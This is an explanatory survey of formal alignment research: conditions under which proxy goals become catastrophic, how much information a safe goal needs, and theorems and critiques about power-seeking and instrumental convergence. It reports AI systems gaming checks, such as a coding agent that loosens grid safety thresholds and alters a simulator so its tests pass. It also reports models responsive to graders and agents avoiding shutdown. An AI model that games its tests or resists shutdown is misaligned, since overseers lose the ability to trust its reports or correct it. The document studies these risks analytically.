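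Neth's main objection is to the compactness condition, which is both too weak and too strong. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can obviously fail in such cases too. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee any harm when the omitted attribute has a high minimum. In one of Neth's examples, true utility is happiness plus beauty, neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20. The best possible utility is about 6.64. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Whether this is an improvement depends on where the world started:

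| Starting happiness and beauty | Utility at the start | Utility at the end | Loss compared with the best | Loss compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 2.4 | −0.25 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 4.25 | 2.4 | 1.75 |

The regret is the same in both rows, but the system does good in the first and harm in the second. Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, that separates the two cases. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's state. When the condition holds, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now, though not necessarily catastrophically worse. Comparing the result with today's state is close to comparing it with baseline value, except that baseline value also includes future progress.

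### Goals that include everything but weigh it wrongly

Cross and colleagues cover one of the kinds of error that Neth says the original model leaves out. Their "tradeoff proxies" are goals that give a higher score for more of any attribute people value, but may trade one attribute for another at a different rate than people would. A system with such a goal takes every opportunity to increase one attribute without reducing another, so it ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no such opportunities remain.

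The theorem is that, if the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, a ν-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a value of ν or less. In other words, every state on the frontier ranks highest under some goal that includes all the right attributes. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI system has a goal based on the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One such goal would lead it to buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible, leaving customers with no satisfaction at all.

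In Neth's example, the worst states on the frontier have only happiness or only beauty, with a utility of 4.25. No tradeoff proxy can leave the world worse off if it starts with 2 units of each, however badly the proxy weighs the two, but some can if it starts with 3 of each. Including every attribute therefore ensures that the outcome is no worse than the worst state on the frontier. A full catastrophe requires a possible state that no other state beats on every attribute and that itself beats no other. Cross and colleagues describe such cases as possible but not very natural.

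This protection requires a complete list of attributes, which is hard to provide. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* notes that a restaurant system with only those two goals might fund a robbery of a wealthier restaurant.

### Existence and probability

All these theorems address whether any catastrophic goal can pass a test. The safety condition requires K(C(r*) | r*), the probability that a project produces a catastrophic goal. If no catastrophic goal can pass and the developers can guarantee that their system passes, this probability is zero. If even one can pass, the theorems alone are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1.

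A simple model shows how much can depend on the kind of error. Suppose the world has a million states, the best is worth 0.9, and 99.9% of states are below a catastrophe threshold of 0.5, just as most arrangements of blocks contain no city. The system always brings about the state that r̂ ranks highest. Consider three ways in which training might go wrong:

| Errors in r̂ | Share of states with the wrong value | Probability of catastrophe |
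|---|---|---|
| One random state gets a random value between 0 and 1 | 0.0001% | about 10% |
| 10,000 random states get random values between 0 and 1 | 1% | about 99.9% |
| Every state's value is off by up to 0.01 | up to 100% | 0 |

In the first case, the system picks the wrong state only if that state's random value exceeds 0.9, a one in ten chance. In the second, about 1,000 states have false values above 0.9, so the system is practically certain to pick one of them, and nearly all are catastrophic. In the third, the chosen state is worth at least 0.88. The first two goals would pass a test that allowed errors in at most 1% of states, but the third, the only safe one, could fail it.

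The main reason for optimism is that real training does not produce random errors. Katja Grace argues in *But exactly how complex and fragile* that values learned from data, even when somewhat wrong, are likely to be much less destructive than values that someone tries to write down. A person writing down values might forget to say that consciousness is good, just as a person describing a face might forget to mention nostrils. A modern machine learning system also has an imperfect idea of a face, but what it produces usually looks very much like one.

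This is a good objection to treating a list with a missing item as the typical error. It is weaker against the spike, because a system that usually produces good faces may still give its highest score to something that isn't a face. Wang and colleagues trained small language models on learned rewards, and the models did not become much worse on ordinary prompts. But a penalty kept the models close to where they started, so the results don't show what the same errors would do in a much more powerful system.

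Cross and colleagues accept that their catastrophic goals may be unlikely, but they do not estimate the probability because they would need a prior over the goals that training might produce. An obvious choice would give goals with shorter descriptions a higher probability, since there is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. But the length of a description depends on the language, or more precisely on the universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), so the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as we like. Suppose a goal's probability halves with each extra bit in its shortest program. A catastrophic goal could then have a probability of around a half in a language that describes it in one bit, and a negligible probability in a language that needs 1,000 bits.

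The same dependence matters less for Marklund and colleagues' argument, because they only need ordinary languages to agree that very short programs do not describe a good city. Estimating K requires actual probabilities, which can differ enormously even between two sensible languages. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* suggests choosing a machine whose preference for simplicity matches that of a real learning algorithm. To do this, researchers would first have to measure which goals that algorithm tends to produce, so they would already need to know a good deal about T(r̂ | r̃).

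## How much information about human preferences a safe goal needs

Assigning a probability to every possible goal is hard, but a simpler quantity may be enough to show that some designers can't produce a safe system. We can calculate how many bits of information about the designer's preferences the system's goal must contain for the system to be safe. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, and 20 bits can pick out one possibility from about a million.

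### Mutual information as a measure of skill

The mutual information between r* and r̂, written I(r*; r̂), is the average number of bits that somebody would learn about the intended goal by finding out the implemented one. In terms of alignment skill,

I(r*; r̂) = Σ P(r*) K(r̂ | r*) log₂( K(r̂ | r*) / Q(r̂) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of goals, and Q(r̂) is how common the implemented goal r̂ is across all designers. A designer with no skill has K(r̂ | r*) = Q(r̂), so every logarithm is 0 and so is the total.

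Suppose half the designers in the courtyard are careful and half are hurried, so telling them apart takes one bit of information. Their written objectives provide 0.61 bits of it, and the goals of their finished robots provide 0.37. Writing therefore loses 0.39 bits, and training loses another 0.24. Training cannot restore the information lost in writing, because nothing computed from r̃ alone can contain more information about r* than r̃ does (the data processing inequality).

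A goal can contain a lot of information about human preferences and still be unsafe, as the example of −r* showed. Less contrived goals have the same problem. The railway goal of Cross and colleagues is wrong only about the crash, so an observer could infer r* from it almost perfectly. Marklund and colleagues showed that a system can learn V*, the expected future reward, from people's choices instead of r*. Anyone who knew how the environment works could calculate r* from V*, up to a constant, so V* contains nearly all the information about r*. Yet an agent that uses V* as its reward still gets stuck at the instrumental goal. Mutual information can therefore prove that a designer's skill is too low, but not that it is high enough.

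### Competent agents with arbitrary goals

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) proves a lower bound on I(r*; r̂) for objectives that score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. In the paper's main example, a coding agent works on software for a power grid, and its objective counts outages. Some outages are protective shutdowns triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. The designer could patch either loophole after noticing it, but there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

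The model has four parts:

- An outcome, o. For the coding agent, this is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs that it will observe.
- The designer's reward for each outcome, r*(o), which is at most 1.
- The probability ρ*(o | π) that policy π leads to outcome o. The agent knows these probabilities.
- The implemented goal, r̂, which the designer settles before the agent learns anything about the environment. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected r̂, and V̂ is the expected value of the result, judged by r*.

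The safety threshold, V†, lies between two reference values. Contemporary value, V₀, is what the best policy achieves if the designer must choose it without any information about r* or the environment. Primordial value, V̄, is what an agent with full knowledge of the environment achieves by maximising an uninformed reward function. The paper is about environments where V₀ is well above V̄. For example, someone who types random commands into the power grid's software will probably leave the lights on, but an expert with an arbitrary goal may rebuild the whole system to suit it.

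Contemporary and primordial value are forerunners of baseline and orthogonal value, and primordial value is the kind of reference point that Marklund and colleagues later criticised and dropped. Its weakness matters little within the theorem, because the theorem's assumptions imply that every uninformed goal does equally well and that V̄ is the average reward of an arbitrary outcome. The criticism applies when someone uses the theorem to draw conclusions about the real world, where they must argue that V̄ is low.

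### The minimum

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about. Its expected attainability is its average attainability over all the environments the designer considers possible. Let p be the greatest expected attainability of any outcome.

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that r* is independent of what is attainable. If V̂ is at least V†, then

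I(r*; r̂) ≥ D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2) / p,

where σ̄ is the standard deviation that goes with primordial value, and

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b, respectively. It is zero when a = b and grows as a and b move apart. The σ̄/2 allows for outcomes with negative reward. If no reward is negative, the proof gives the same bound with V̄ alone.

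This story adapts a toy case that Marklund and colleagues use to explain the result. A traveller with an allergy can safely eat only one dish in a hundred, and no rule predicts which. The trip will end in one of 1,000 towns, each with its own dishes, and the traveller cannot find out beforehand which town. Before leaving, the traveller ranks all the dishes, and an assistant will later order the highest-ranked dish on the local menu. Each dish's attainability, the probability that it is on that menu, is 1/1,000. A random ranking leads to a safe meal 1% of the time, so primordial value is 0.01.

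How much must the ranking reveal about the allergy to make the meal safe half the time?

1. The ranking determines a top dish for every town. It therefore contains at least as much information about the allergy as a list of those 1,000 dishes.
2. No rule connects the dishes, so information about one town's menu is useless in another. The bits for different towns add up.
3. In a single town, a blind choice succeeds 1% of the time. Raising that to 50% takes at least D(0.5 ‖ 0.01) = 2.33 bits.
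4. The traveller could describe some towns' dishes carefully and neglect others, but the shape of D ensures that this never brings the total below 1,000 times the cost at the average success rate.

The ranking needs at least 2,330 bits, although the assistant will order only one meal. Nearly all of those bits are about towns the traveller never visits.

The general proof starts from the fact that the agent cannot bring about any outcome with an average probability above p. If p is 1/1,000, then at best the agent is equally likely to reach each of the 1,000 outcomes that r̂ ranks highest. Those 1,000 outcomes must then have an average true reward of at least V†, so a high true reward for the top outcome alone is not enough. Marklund and colleagues compare the list to a contingency plan, with another safe outcome ready whenever the previous one is unattainable.

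### How large the minimum is

With a threshold of 0.5 and 0.01 for the primordial term, the KL factor is

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits.

The minimum then depends on attainability:

| Greatest expected attainability | Minimum information about r* | As stored data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 bits | less than a byte |
| One in a thousand | 2,330 bits | 0.3 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 2.33 million bits | 0.3 megabytes |
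| One in a trillion | 2.33 trillion bits | 0.3 terabytes |

The third row lists about as much information as a short novel in plain text, which a determined designer could write. The last row lists as much as a million such novels.

The KL factor makes much less difference. Reducing the primordial term from 0.01 to one in a million raises the KL factor from 2.33 bits to 9.0, and reducing the term to one in 10¹⁰⁰ raises the factor to 165. A stricter threshold also raises the KL factor fairly little. If r* is 1 for safe outcomes and 0 for all others, V̂ is the probability of a safe outcome, and a threshold of 0.99 corresponds to a δ of 0.01 in the safety condition. With a primordial term of 0.01, the KL factor is then 6.5 bits, less than three times its value for a threshold of 0.5.

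Whether the demand is prohibitive therefore depends mainly on attainability, which nobody has measured for a real system. Marklund and colleagues think the demand is prohibitive for the coding agent, because a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

This estimate is questionable because the theorem depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one record in a hundred is safe, picking out a safe one takes 6.6 bits, however long each record is. The KL factor reaches terabytes only if about one record in 2 to the power of several trillion is safe. Safe records might be that rare if we count every possible string of data as an outcome, since nearly all such strings are gibberish. But no agent could make the world produce most of that gibberish, so what is attainable would no longer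 be independent of what is good, and the theorem would not apply.

### When one preference covers many outcomes

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that rewards are independent, because real preferences ignore most details. Suppose the coding agent's record includes the results of 40 fair coin tosses that matter to nobody. No agent can make a particular sequence of tosses happen with a probability above 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. The same limit applies to every full record, so the minimum is at least 0.3 terabytes. If the record leaves out the tosses, this reason for a large minimum disappears. The theorem still holds for the longer record, because its assumptions imply that each sequence of tosses changes how good the outcome is, in a way nobody can predict from the other sequences.

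Theorem 2 allows for this by sorting outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, but p is now the greatest expected attainability of any cell, meaning the average chance that a capable agent could bring about some outcome in it. If all 2⁴⁰ sequences of tosses are in one cell, the tosses no longer affect p.

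Marklund and colleagues doubt that this rescues the designer. They consider environments without chance, in which similar outcomes are about equally attainable. If an agent can bring about either every outcome in a cell or none of them, the cell is exactly as attainable as a single outcome, and the minimum stays where it was. But the result is very different if outcomes in the same cell become attainable independently of each other. Take a cell of a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million:

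| How attainability varies within a cell | Attainability of the cell | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together or none | One in a million | 2.33 million bits |
| Each outcome independently | 63% | 3.7 bits |

The second row seems closer to the truth for broad categories. "The grid works and its protections are intact" can be true in countless ways, and a very capable agent could nearly always find one.

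Preferences also follow rules that apply across cells. If the traveller is allergic to one of 1,024 ingredients, the same 10 bits identify it in every town. Inverse reward design makes a similar assumption when it represents r* as a weighted sum of features. With 50 features and 16 bits per weight, a complete description of r* takes 800 bits, so no goal can contain more than 800 bits of information about r*. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 2 covers only an extreme form of generalisation and leave other forms to future work.

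*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) finds the same dividing line in a learning problem, where the learner knows only that the true reward belongs to some family of reward functions. Suppose that, for arbitrarily many pairs of answers, the family contains every possible combination of preferences. Knowing which answer is better in some pairs then reveals nothing about the others. When the learner picks an answer from a pair it has not seen, the answer is worthless with probability one half, and no finite number of examples is enough. Designers can hope to succeed only because human preferences have more structure than this. How much more structure they have, and whether a short rule also covers unfamiliar outcomes, are empirical questions that neither theorem settles.

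### Other ways round the bound

The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to what is attainable. But people put fences round flower beds and fuses in electrical circuits, which make some bad outcomes hard to bring about. A robot whose goal ignores flowers is safe in the fenced courtyard. The fence reduces how much information r̂ must contain, at least until an agent is capable enough to remove it.

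A designer can also specify behaviour instead of outcomes. Contemporary value requires no information about r*, because a system that follows a simple fixed policy achieves it. In the toy case, a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. If 90% of policies are safe and 1% of outcomes are, an agent that acts at random exceeds a threshold of 0.5 with zero bits, while a highly capable agent with an outcome-based goal needs millions of bits. However, V₀ may be no better than what would have happened without the agent.

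The amount of information needed also depends on when the traveller provides it. If the assistant could phone the traveller from the restaurant, they would have to discuss only one menu, and getting a safe meal half the time might take only a few bits instead of 2,330. Most of the 2,330 bits are needed because the goal is settled before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable.

The agent's perfect knowledge of its environment is also an idealisation. An assistant who could not read the menu might miss the top-ranked dish, so errors in the ranking would affect the meal less. The same paper proves that a suitably constrained agent can beat contemporary value with hardly any information about r*. A trained model with frozen parameters does not explicitly maximise an objective while in use, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems behave as if they did.

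### Whether human text supplies the bits

A language model has read an enormous amount about what people want before anyone gives it a task, so it may seem that the designer's share of the work is small. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* models the transfer of information as a chain,

r* → M → r̂,

in which the implemented goal depends on r* only through a message M. If M always has the same length, it must be at least I(r*; r̂) bits long. If its length can vary, the average may be slightly shorter, but by no more than log₂(I(r*; r̂) + 1) + log₂ e. For a minimum of 2.33 million bits, that saves at most 23.

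The chain does not require the designer to write M personally. Human preferences have shaped what people write, so someone who knew almost nothing about people could learn a great deal about r* from reading that text. Counted this way, the text is part of M.

We can also start from a prior that already takes the text into account. The text then counts as part of the training stage, T, and contributes no bits. But this prior is much narrower, so the designer has less left to explain. It makes some outcomes far more likely to be good than others, and a goal based on people's general wishes can do much better than an arbitrary one. Both ways of counting describe the same help from the text, so mixing them would count that help twice or not at all.

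A text corpus of 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from a vocabulary of about 130,000, takes up roughly 500 trillion bits before compression. This is about 200 times the minimum for an attainability of one in a trillion, although only a fraction of the text concerns what people value. The network's storage capacity is a tighter limit. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters can store at most 16 trillion bits, which must cover its goal and everything else. If the greatest attainability were one in ten trillion, the minimum would be 23 trillion bits, so no goal stored in that network could meet it.

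The bound, however, applies to the information in r̂, not to everything a network has learned. A model can accurately predict what people would approve of and still pursue something else. Optimists reply that training only has to supply a pointer to the right concept. If the model already has a million concepts and one of them is "what the designer would want", 20 bits are enough to select it. A common answer is that the pointer is useful only because the model learned the concept in pretraining, so the lower bound still holds. That is correct, but it does not make the designer's task harder, since bits are far easier to get from existing text than from new human judgements.

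The weak part of the pointer argument is T. The concept closest to "what the designer would want" may be "what a grader would score highly", and most training examples do not distinguish the two. Reinforcement learning made successive versions of OpenAI's o3 more responsive to what they believed graders rewarded, so training can move a system towards the second concept even when its training data includes plenty about human wishes. Both goals may contain billions of bits of information about r*, and we cannot use mutual information to tell which one the system has.

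### Limits on feedback and agreement

Other researchers have looked for the bottleneck in the people who give feedback. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, describes feedback as passing through two stages. A person first forms a judgement about what they want and then expresses it, and each stage can transmit only a limited number of bits. The capacity of the whole process, C, is at most that of the narrower stage. Suppose there are n equally likely things the person might want, and any wrong guess counts as a complete failure. A standard result called Fano's inequality then gives

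probability of failure ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ n.

With a capacity of 3 bits, a learner fails at least 60% of the time when there are 1,024 possibilities, and at least 80% of the time when there are about a million. The formula does not include the number of training examples, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot overcome the limit. But in this model the learner gets one piece of feedback about each new target. Further questions about the same target could provide more information, unless the limit comes from the person's own judgement.

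The required capacity here grows only with the logarithm of n, so a thousandfold increase in the number of possibilities requires 10 more bits. In Theorem 1, making every outcome a thousand times less attainable multiplies the number of bits required by a thousand. The requirements scale differently because Cao's learner has to get one target right at a time, while r̂ has to work in every environment at once.

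*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* goes further and describes reward hacking as the inevitable consequence of optimising under information bottlenecks, an idea it calls the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. But compression causes harm only if the missing bits change which option the system ranks highest. A proxy can drop the 40 coin tosses, for example, without any harm.

Conversation helps reduce the drawbacks of settling a goal in advance, but it adds communication overhead. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asked how long people and capable AI agents would take to coordinate, and when this is computationally feasible. The later *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* treats alignment as a problem of agreement, in which a group of people and AI systems must agree on a list of objectives, within a small margin and with high probability.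 Nayebi proves a lower bound on the communication this takes. Once either the group or the list is large enough, no amount of computing power or rationality removes the overhead.

The length of the list has much the same role as the contingency plan in Theorem 1. In the worst case, every state of the world needs its own objective, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of things that vary. A short list of objectives that covers the dangerous cases would greatly reduce the communication needed to reach agreement, just as a short rule about ingredients would save the traveller from ranking every dish. Nayebi's result also includes communication that the single-designer model leaves out, because when r* has to represent many people, they must also reach agreement among themselves.

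## Whether wrong goals tend to make a system seek power

A designer who cannot get enough information about r* into a system will end up with a wrong goal, but most wrong goals might be harmless. The main reason to expect worse is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the best-known version in 2012. A robot cannot deliver parcels or find green doors after someone switches it off. If most wrong goals give a capable system a reason to take control away from people, most of the misses in K could lie in the catastrophic set.

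Alexander Turner and four colleagues turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how much reward an agent could collect from its position, averaged over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent stuck in one state forever then has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a single state, while one that can settle in any of three states has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three rewards. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most reward functions keeps more options open. The theorem covers only agents that follow the best policy for their reward, which real systems rarely do.

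### The counting argument

Turner and Tadepalli removed that restriction. Suppose a goal gives the three endings of their Pac-Man game, death, an apple and a cherry, the values 10, 5 and 0, so that an agent maximising it walks into the ghost. There are six ways to distribute the same three values:

| Death | Apple | Cherry | What the agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
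| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

These six goals form an orbit, the set of all goals we can make from one goal by redistributing its values among the outcomes. Staying alive is best for Pac-Man under four of the six, because he survives in two of the three outcomes.

For larger problems, Turner and Tadepalli define a property called n-retargetability. A way of making decisions is n-retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if there are n ways of rearranging values that meet three conditions:

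- Each rearrangement turns every goal in the orbit that leads to A into one that leads to B.
- The new goals are among those under consideration.
- Two different rearrangements never produce the same goal, even if they start from different goals.

In Pac-Man, A is death, B is the two fruits, and n is 2, because we can swap death's value with the apple's or the cherry's.

To prove this, suppose m goals in an orbit lead to A. Each of the n rearrangements turns them into m different goals that lead to B, and no two rearrangements produce the same goal, so at least n × m goals in the orbit lead to B. Therefore, in every orbit, at least n times as many goals lead to B as lead to A.

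The agent could be an imperfect maximiser that tries actions at random for a while, estimates their rewards and then repeats the best one. But it has to be competent enough for a change of goal to change what it achieves. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so changing its reward cannot make it go anywhere else. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If the reward gives each item a fixed positive value and the trained agent stays in the first room for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values would make the agent leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power over the world.

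### From counting goals to probabilities

The theorem counts every goal in an orbit once, but a designer aims at one of them, and K may give that intended goal a million times the probability of a rearranged version. The following bound relates the theorem's count to K's probabilities. It follows from the theorem's construction, though Turner and Tadepalli do not state it.

Let g be any goal that leads a system to avoid power, and let g₁, …, gₙ be its n power-seeking variants. Suppose K never gives g more than c times the probability of any of these variants. The variants of different goals never coincide, so we can add up their probabilities without counting any twice:

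P(seeks power) ≥ Σ [ K(g₁ | r*) + … + K(gₙ | r*) ] ≥ Σ n K(g | r*)/c = (n/c) × P(avoids power),

where the sums run over all goals g that avoid power. Power-seeking is therefore at least n/c times as probable as avoiding power. With n = 1,000 and c = 10, it is at least 100 times as probable. With c = 1,000,000, the bound is 0.001, which says almost nothing, since it is consistent with power-seeking being either rare or nearly certain.

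The value of c reflects most of what we want to know about a designer's skill. Suppose a designer gets the intended goal 90% of the time, and that this goal does not lead to power-seeking. The goal's 1,000 variants share the remaining 10%, so at least one of them has a probability of 0.0001 or less. Then c is at least 9,000 and the bound is at most 0.11. The theorem therefore cannot show that skilled designers are rare.

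The same reasoning could still apply to the designer's failures if we leave out the intended goal and consider only the wrong goals. Among these, c may be much smaller, because nobody was aiming at any of them. With n = 1,000 and c = 10 among the wrong goals, at least 99% of the failures would produce a system that seeks power. For this designer, that would be at least 9.9% of all projects.

The variants also need not be equally likely. If K gives g at most c₁ times the probability of the first variant, c₂ times that of the second, and so on, the bound becomes 1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + … + 1/cₙ. Three variants with c = 10 contribute 0.3, while 997 variants with c = 1,000,000 contribute about 0.001. A few plausible power-seeking goals therefore add much more to the bound than many far-fetched ones.

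Most variants are far-fetched if we allow every rearrangement. In a world with a trillion states, a typical variant swaps the value of delivering a parcel with the value of some particular arrangement of dust. Practical rewards depend on a few features, such as the four kinds of items in Montezuma's Revenge. Four item values have at most 24 arrangements, so n is much smaller, but each variant is more plausible. The theorem may also stop applying. If every item has a negative value, the agent does best to collect nothing, and swapping those values won't make it leave the room for a sword.

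### Goals that fit the training data

Training rules out many goals, but it may leave dangerous ones. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call the remaining goals the "training-compatible goal set". This set contains every reward function under which the trained system's actions in training were the best available. For the CoinRun agent, it includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

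They then put the system in a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. Shutting down earns a reward once, while some other states can be visited repeatedly. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the goal gives 1 for shutdown and 0.05 per step in one room. Staying in the room forever is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the system shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, staying is worth 10 and shutdown 0.05, so the system carries on. The swap affects only states that never occurred in training, so the new goal fits the training data just as well as the old one. If there are n such rooms, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set avoid shutdown, which is at least 99% for 99 rooms.

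To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the set, which means c = 1 in the bound above. They list this as a simplifying assumption, along with a high discount factor and rewards that are never negative. The assumption about rewards matters because a system that loses reward at every step until it shuts down would do best to shut down at once. They also assume that the system can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training, and that the shutdown state is new. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a system that reached the same shutdown state during training.

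Turner now rejects the step from counting to probability. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) describes the two power-seeking papers as "irrelevant counting arguments" and borrows an objection from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Suppose a neural network learns to add four-digit numbers from a sample of problems. A function that fits the sample can give any answers to the other problems, and a random answer is right about once in 20,000 tries, so nearly all functions that fit the sample fail on new problems. Yet researchers have trained networks that solve new problems well. Counting functions therefore badly mispredicts what training produces, and Turner sees no reason to trust counting to predict goals.

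This is a strong objection to c = 1, but it doesn't show that c is large for power-seeking goals in particular, since the tendencies that favour correct addition might also favour some simple power-seeking goal. Turner accepts that scheming remains possible and suggests that a better argument would have to estimate how many settings of a network's weights, rather than how many functions, lead to each kind of behaviour. This is close to estimating T(r̂ | r̃), and Turner thinks nobody yet understands training well enough to calculate it.

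The essay is also about language models that developers pretrain and then train with a little reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a reply to a reader, Turner agreed that training a system for a very long time on outcomes in rich environments could be a very bad idea, because it might well produce an agent with broad aims. The versions of OpenAI's o3 that became more responsive to graders during reinforcement learning seem closer to this longer training on outcomes.

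### What the theorems leave out

The philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes them as follows:

- Goal realisation: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

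Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few of them would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Only the third claim would put most wrong goals in the catastrophic set. Thorstad argues that the theorems mainly support a conclusion about avoiding shutdown, and that Turner and colleagues' further step, to taking resources from everyone else, is a conjecture with little argument behind it. An agent that wants to save whales has more power, in the theorems' sense, when it is better placed to save them. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, challenges the argument at an earlier point. The argument relies on the idea that some means "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues that philosophers' accounts of promotion undermine its worrying conclusions.

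Thorstad's second challenge is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the system does things like counting sheep and can move around freely but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearranged goals lead the system into Dreamland. One could then make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. If we make the natural reply that the number of sheep-counting states should not matter because a sensible agent would value them all about equally, then the number of states outside shutdown should not matter much either.

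The same problem arose with the 40 coin tosses that nobody cared about. We can make n as large as we like by describing outcomes in more detail, but this does not change what a training run will produce. Any such increase in n must therefore come with an increase in c, unless the extra variants are goals that training could instil.

The third challenge is to c itself. Suppose a person gives helping an old lady across the road a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping these values gives a person who is mildly pleased by robbery and horrified by helping. Some people may be like that, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have been. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more ways to rearrange the values so that the person favors a crime, but it doesn't make crime much more likely. Thorstad expects the same of an AI system that can learn about morality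 and has reasonably good training data. On this view, K gives a decent goal far more probability than each of its rearranged versions, however many there are.

Thorstad offers little direct evidence about AI systems. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, the language model GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can give the right answer, but not that it would act on it. The email agents that Li and colleagues tested did harm in most cases before the researchers' additional training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that moral knowledge is enough to prevent harm. They rarely did harm afterwards, which supports Thorstad's broader point that the probability of such behaviour depends heavily on training, which a count of goals leaves out.

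### What random goals would favour

Even if K did pick goals at random, the result might not be what Bostrom feared. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Under this assumption, every way the world could go has the same expected value, and learning how much the agent values some of them reveals nothing about the rest. In a single decision between two options, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to disempower humanity.

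Gallow does find that random desires bias an agent towards three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve its current desires, and those that lead to more choices later. The last is essentially the Pac-Man result. But more choices do not always mean a longer life. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, for up to five rounds. It has six possible plans: stop at any one of the five opportunities, or play every round. If it is equally likely to adopt each plan, it has a 5/6 chance of playing the first round, although playing all five would kill it about 60% of the time.

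Gallow therefore accepts an even-handed K but disputes what follows from it. The argument also assumes that the agent may have preferences about anything, including its own actions and how it dies. Training is likely to produce much more regular goals, so the roulette player is no better a forecast than a uniform draw from the training-compatible goals. On the second bias, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

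Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, starts from similar assumptions but finds more support for instrumental convergence. Tarsney allows any distribution of goals that treats all outcomes alike, gives every region of possible goals some probability, and excludes complete indifference. Here, a position gives an agent more power if it offers a wider range of gambles over outcomes. If one position's range contains all of another's, with a margin in every direction, an agent with random goals will almost certainly choose the position with the wider range. Survival and free information usually increase power in roughly this way.

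Real choices usually close off some possibilities and open others, in which case there may be no fact about which position is more powerful. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Position 1 lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Position 2 lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each.

| | Expected value of position 1 | Expected value of position 2 |
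|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent satisfied with every outcome but one wants protection against that outcome, while an agent satisfied with only one outcome wants help reaching it. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Predicting choices in such cases requires knowing what kinds of goals training tends to produce, even if training treats all outcomes alike.

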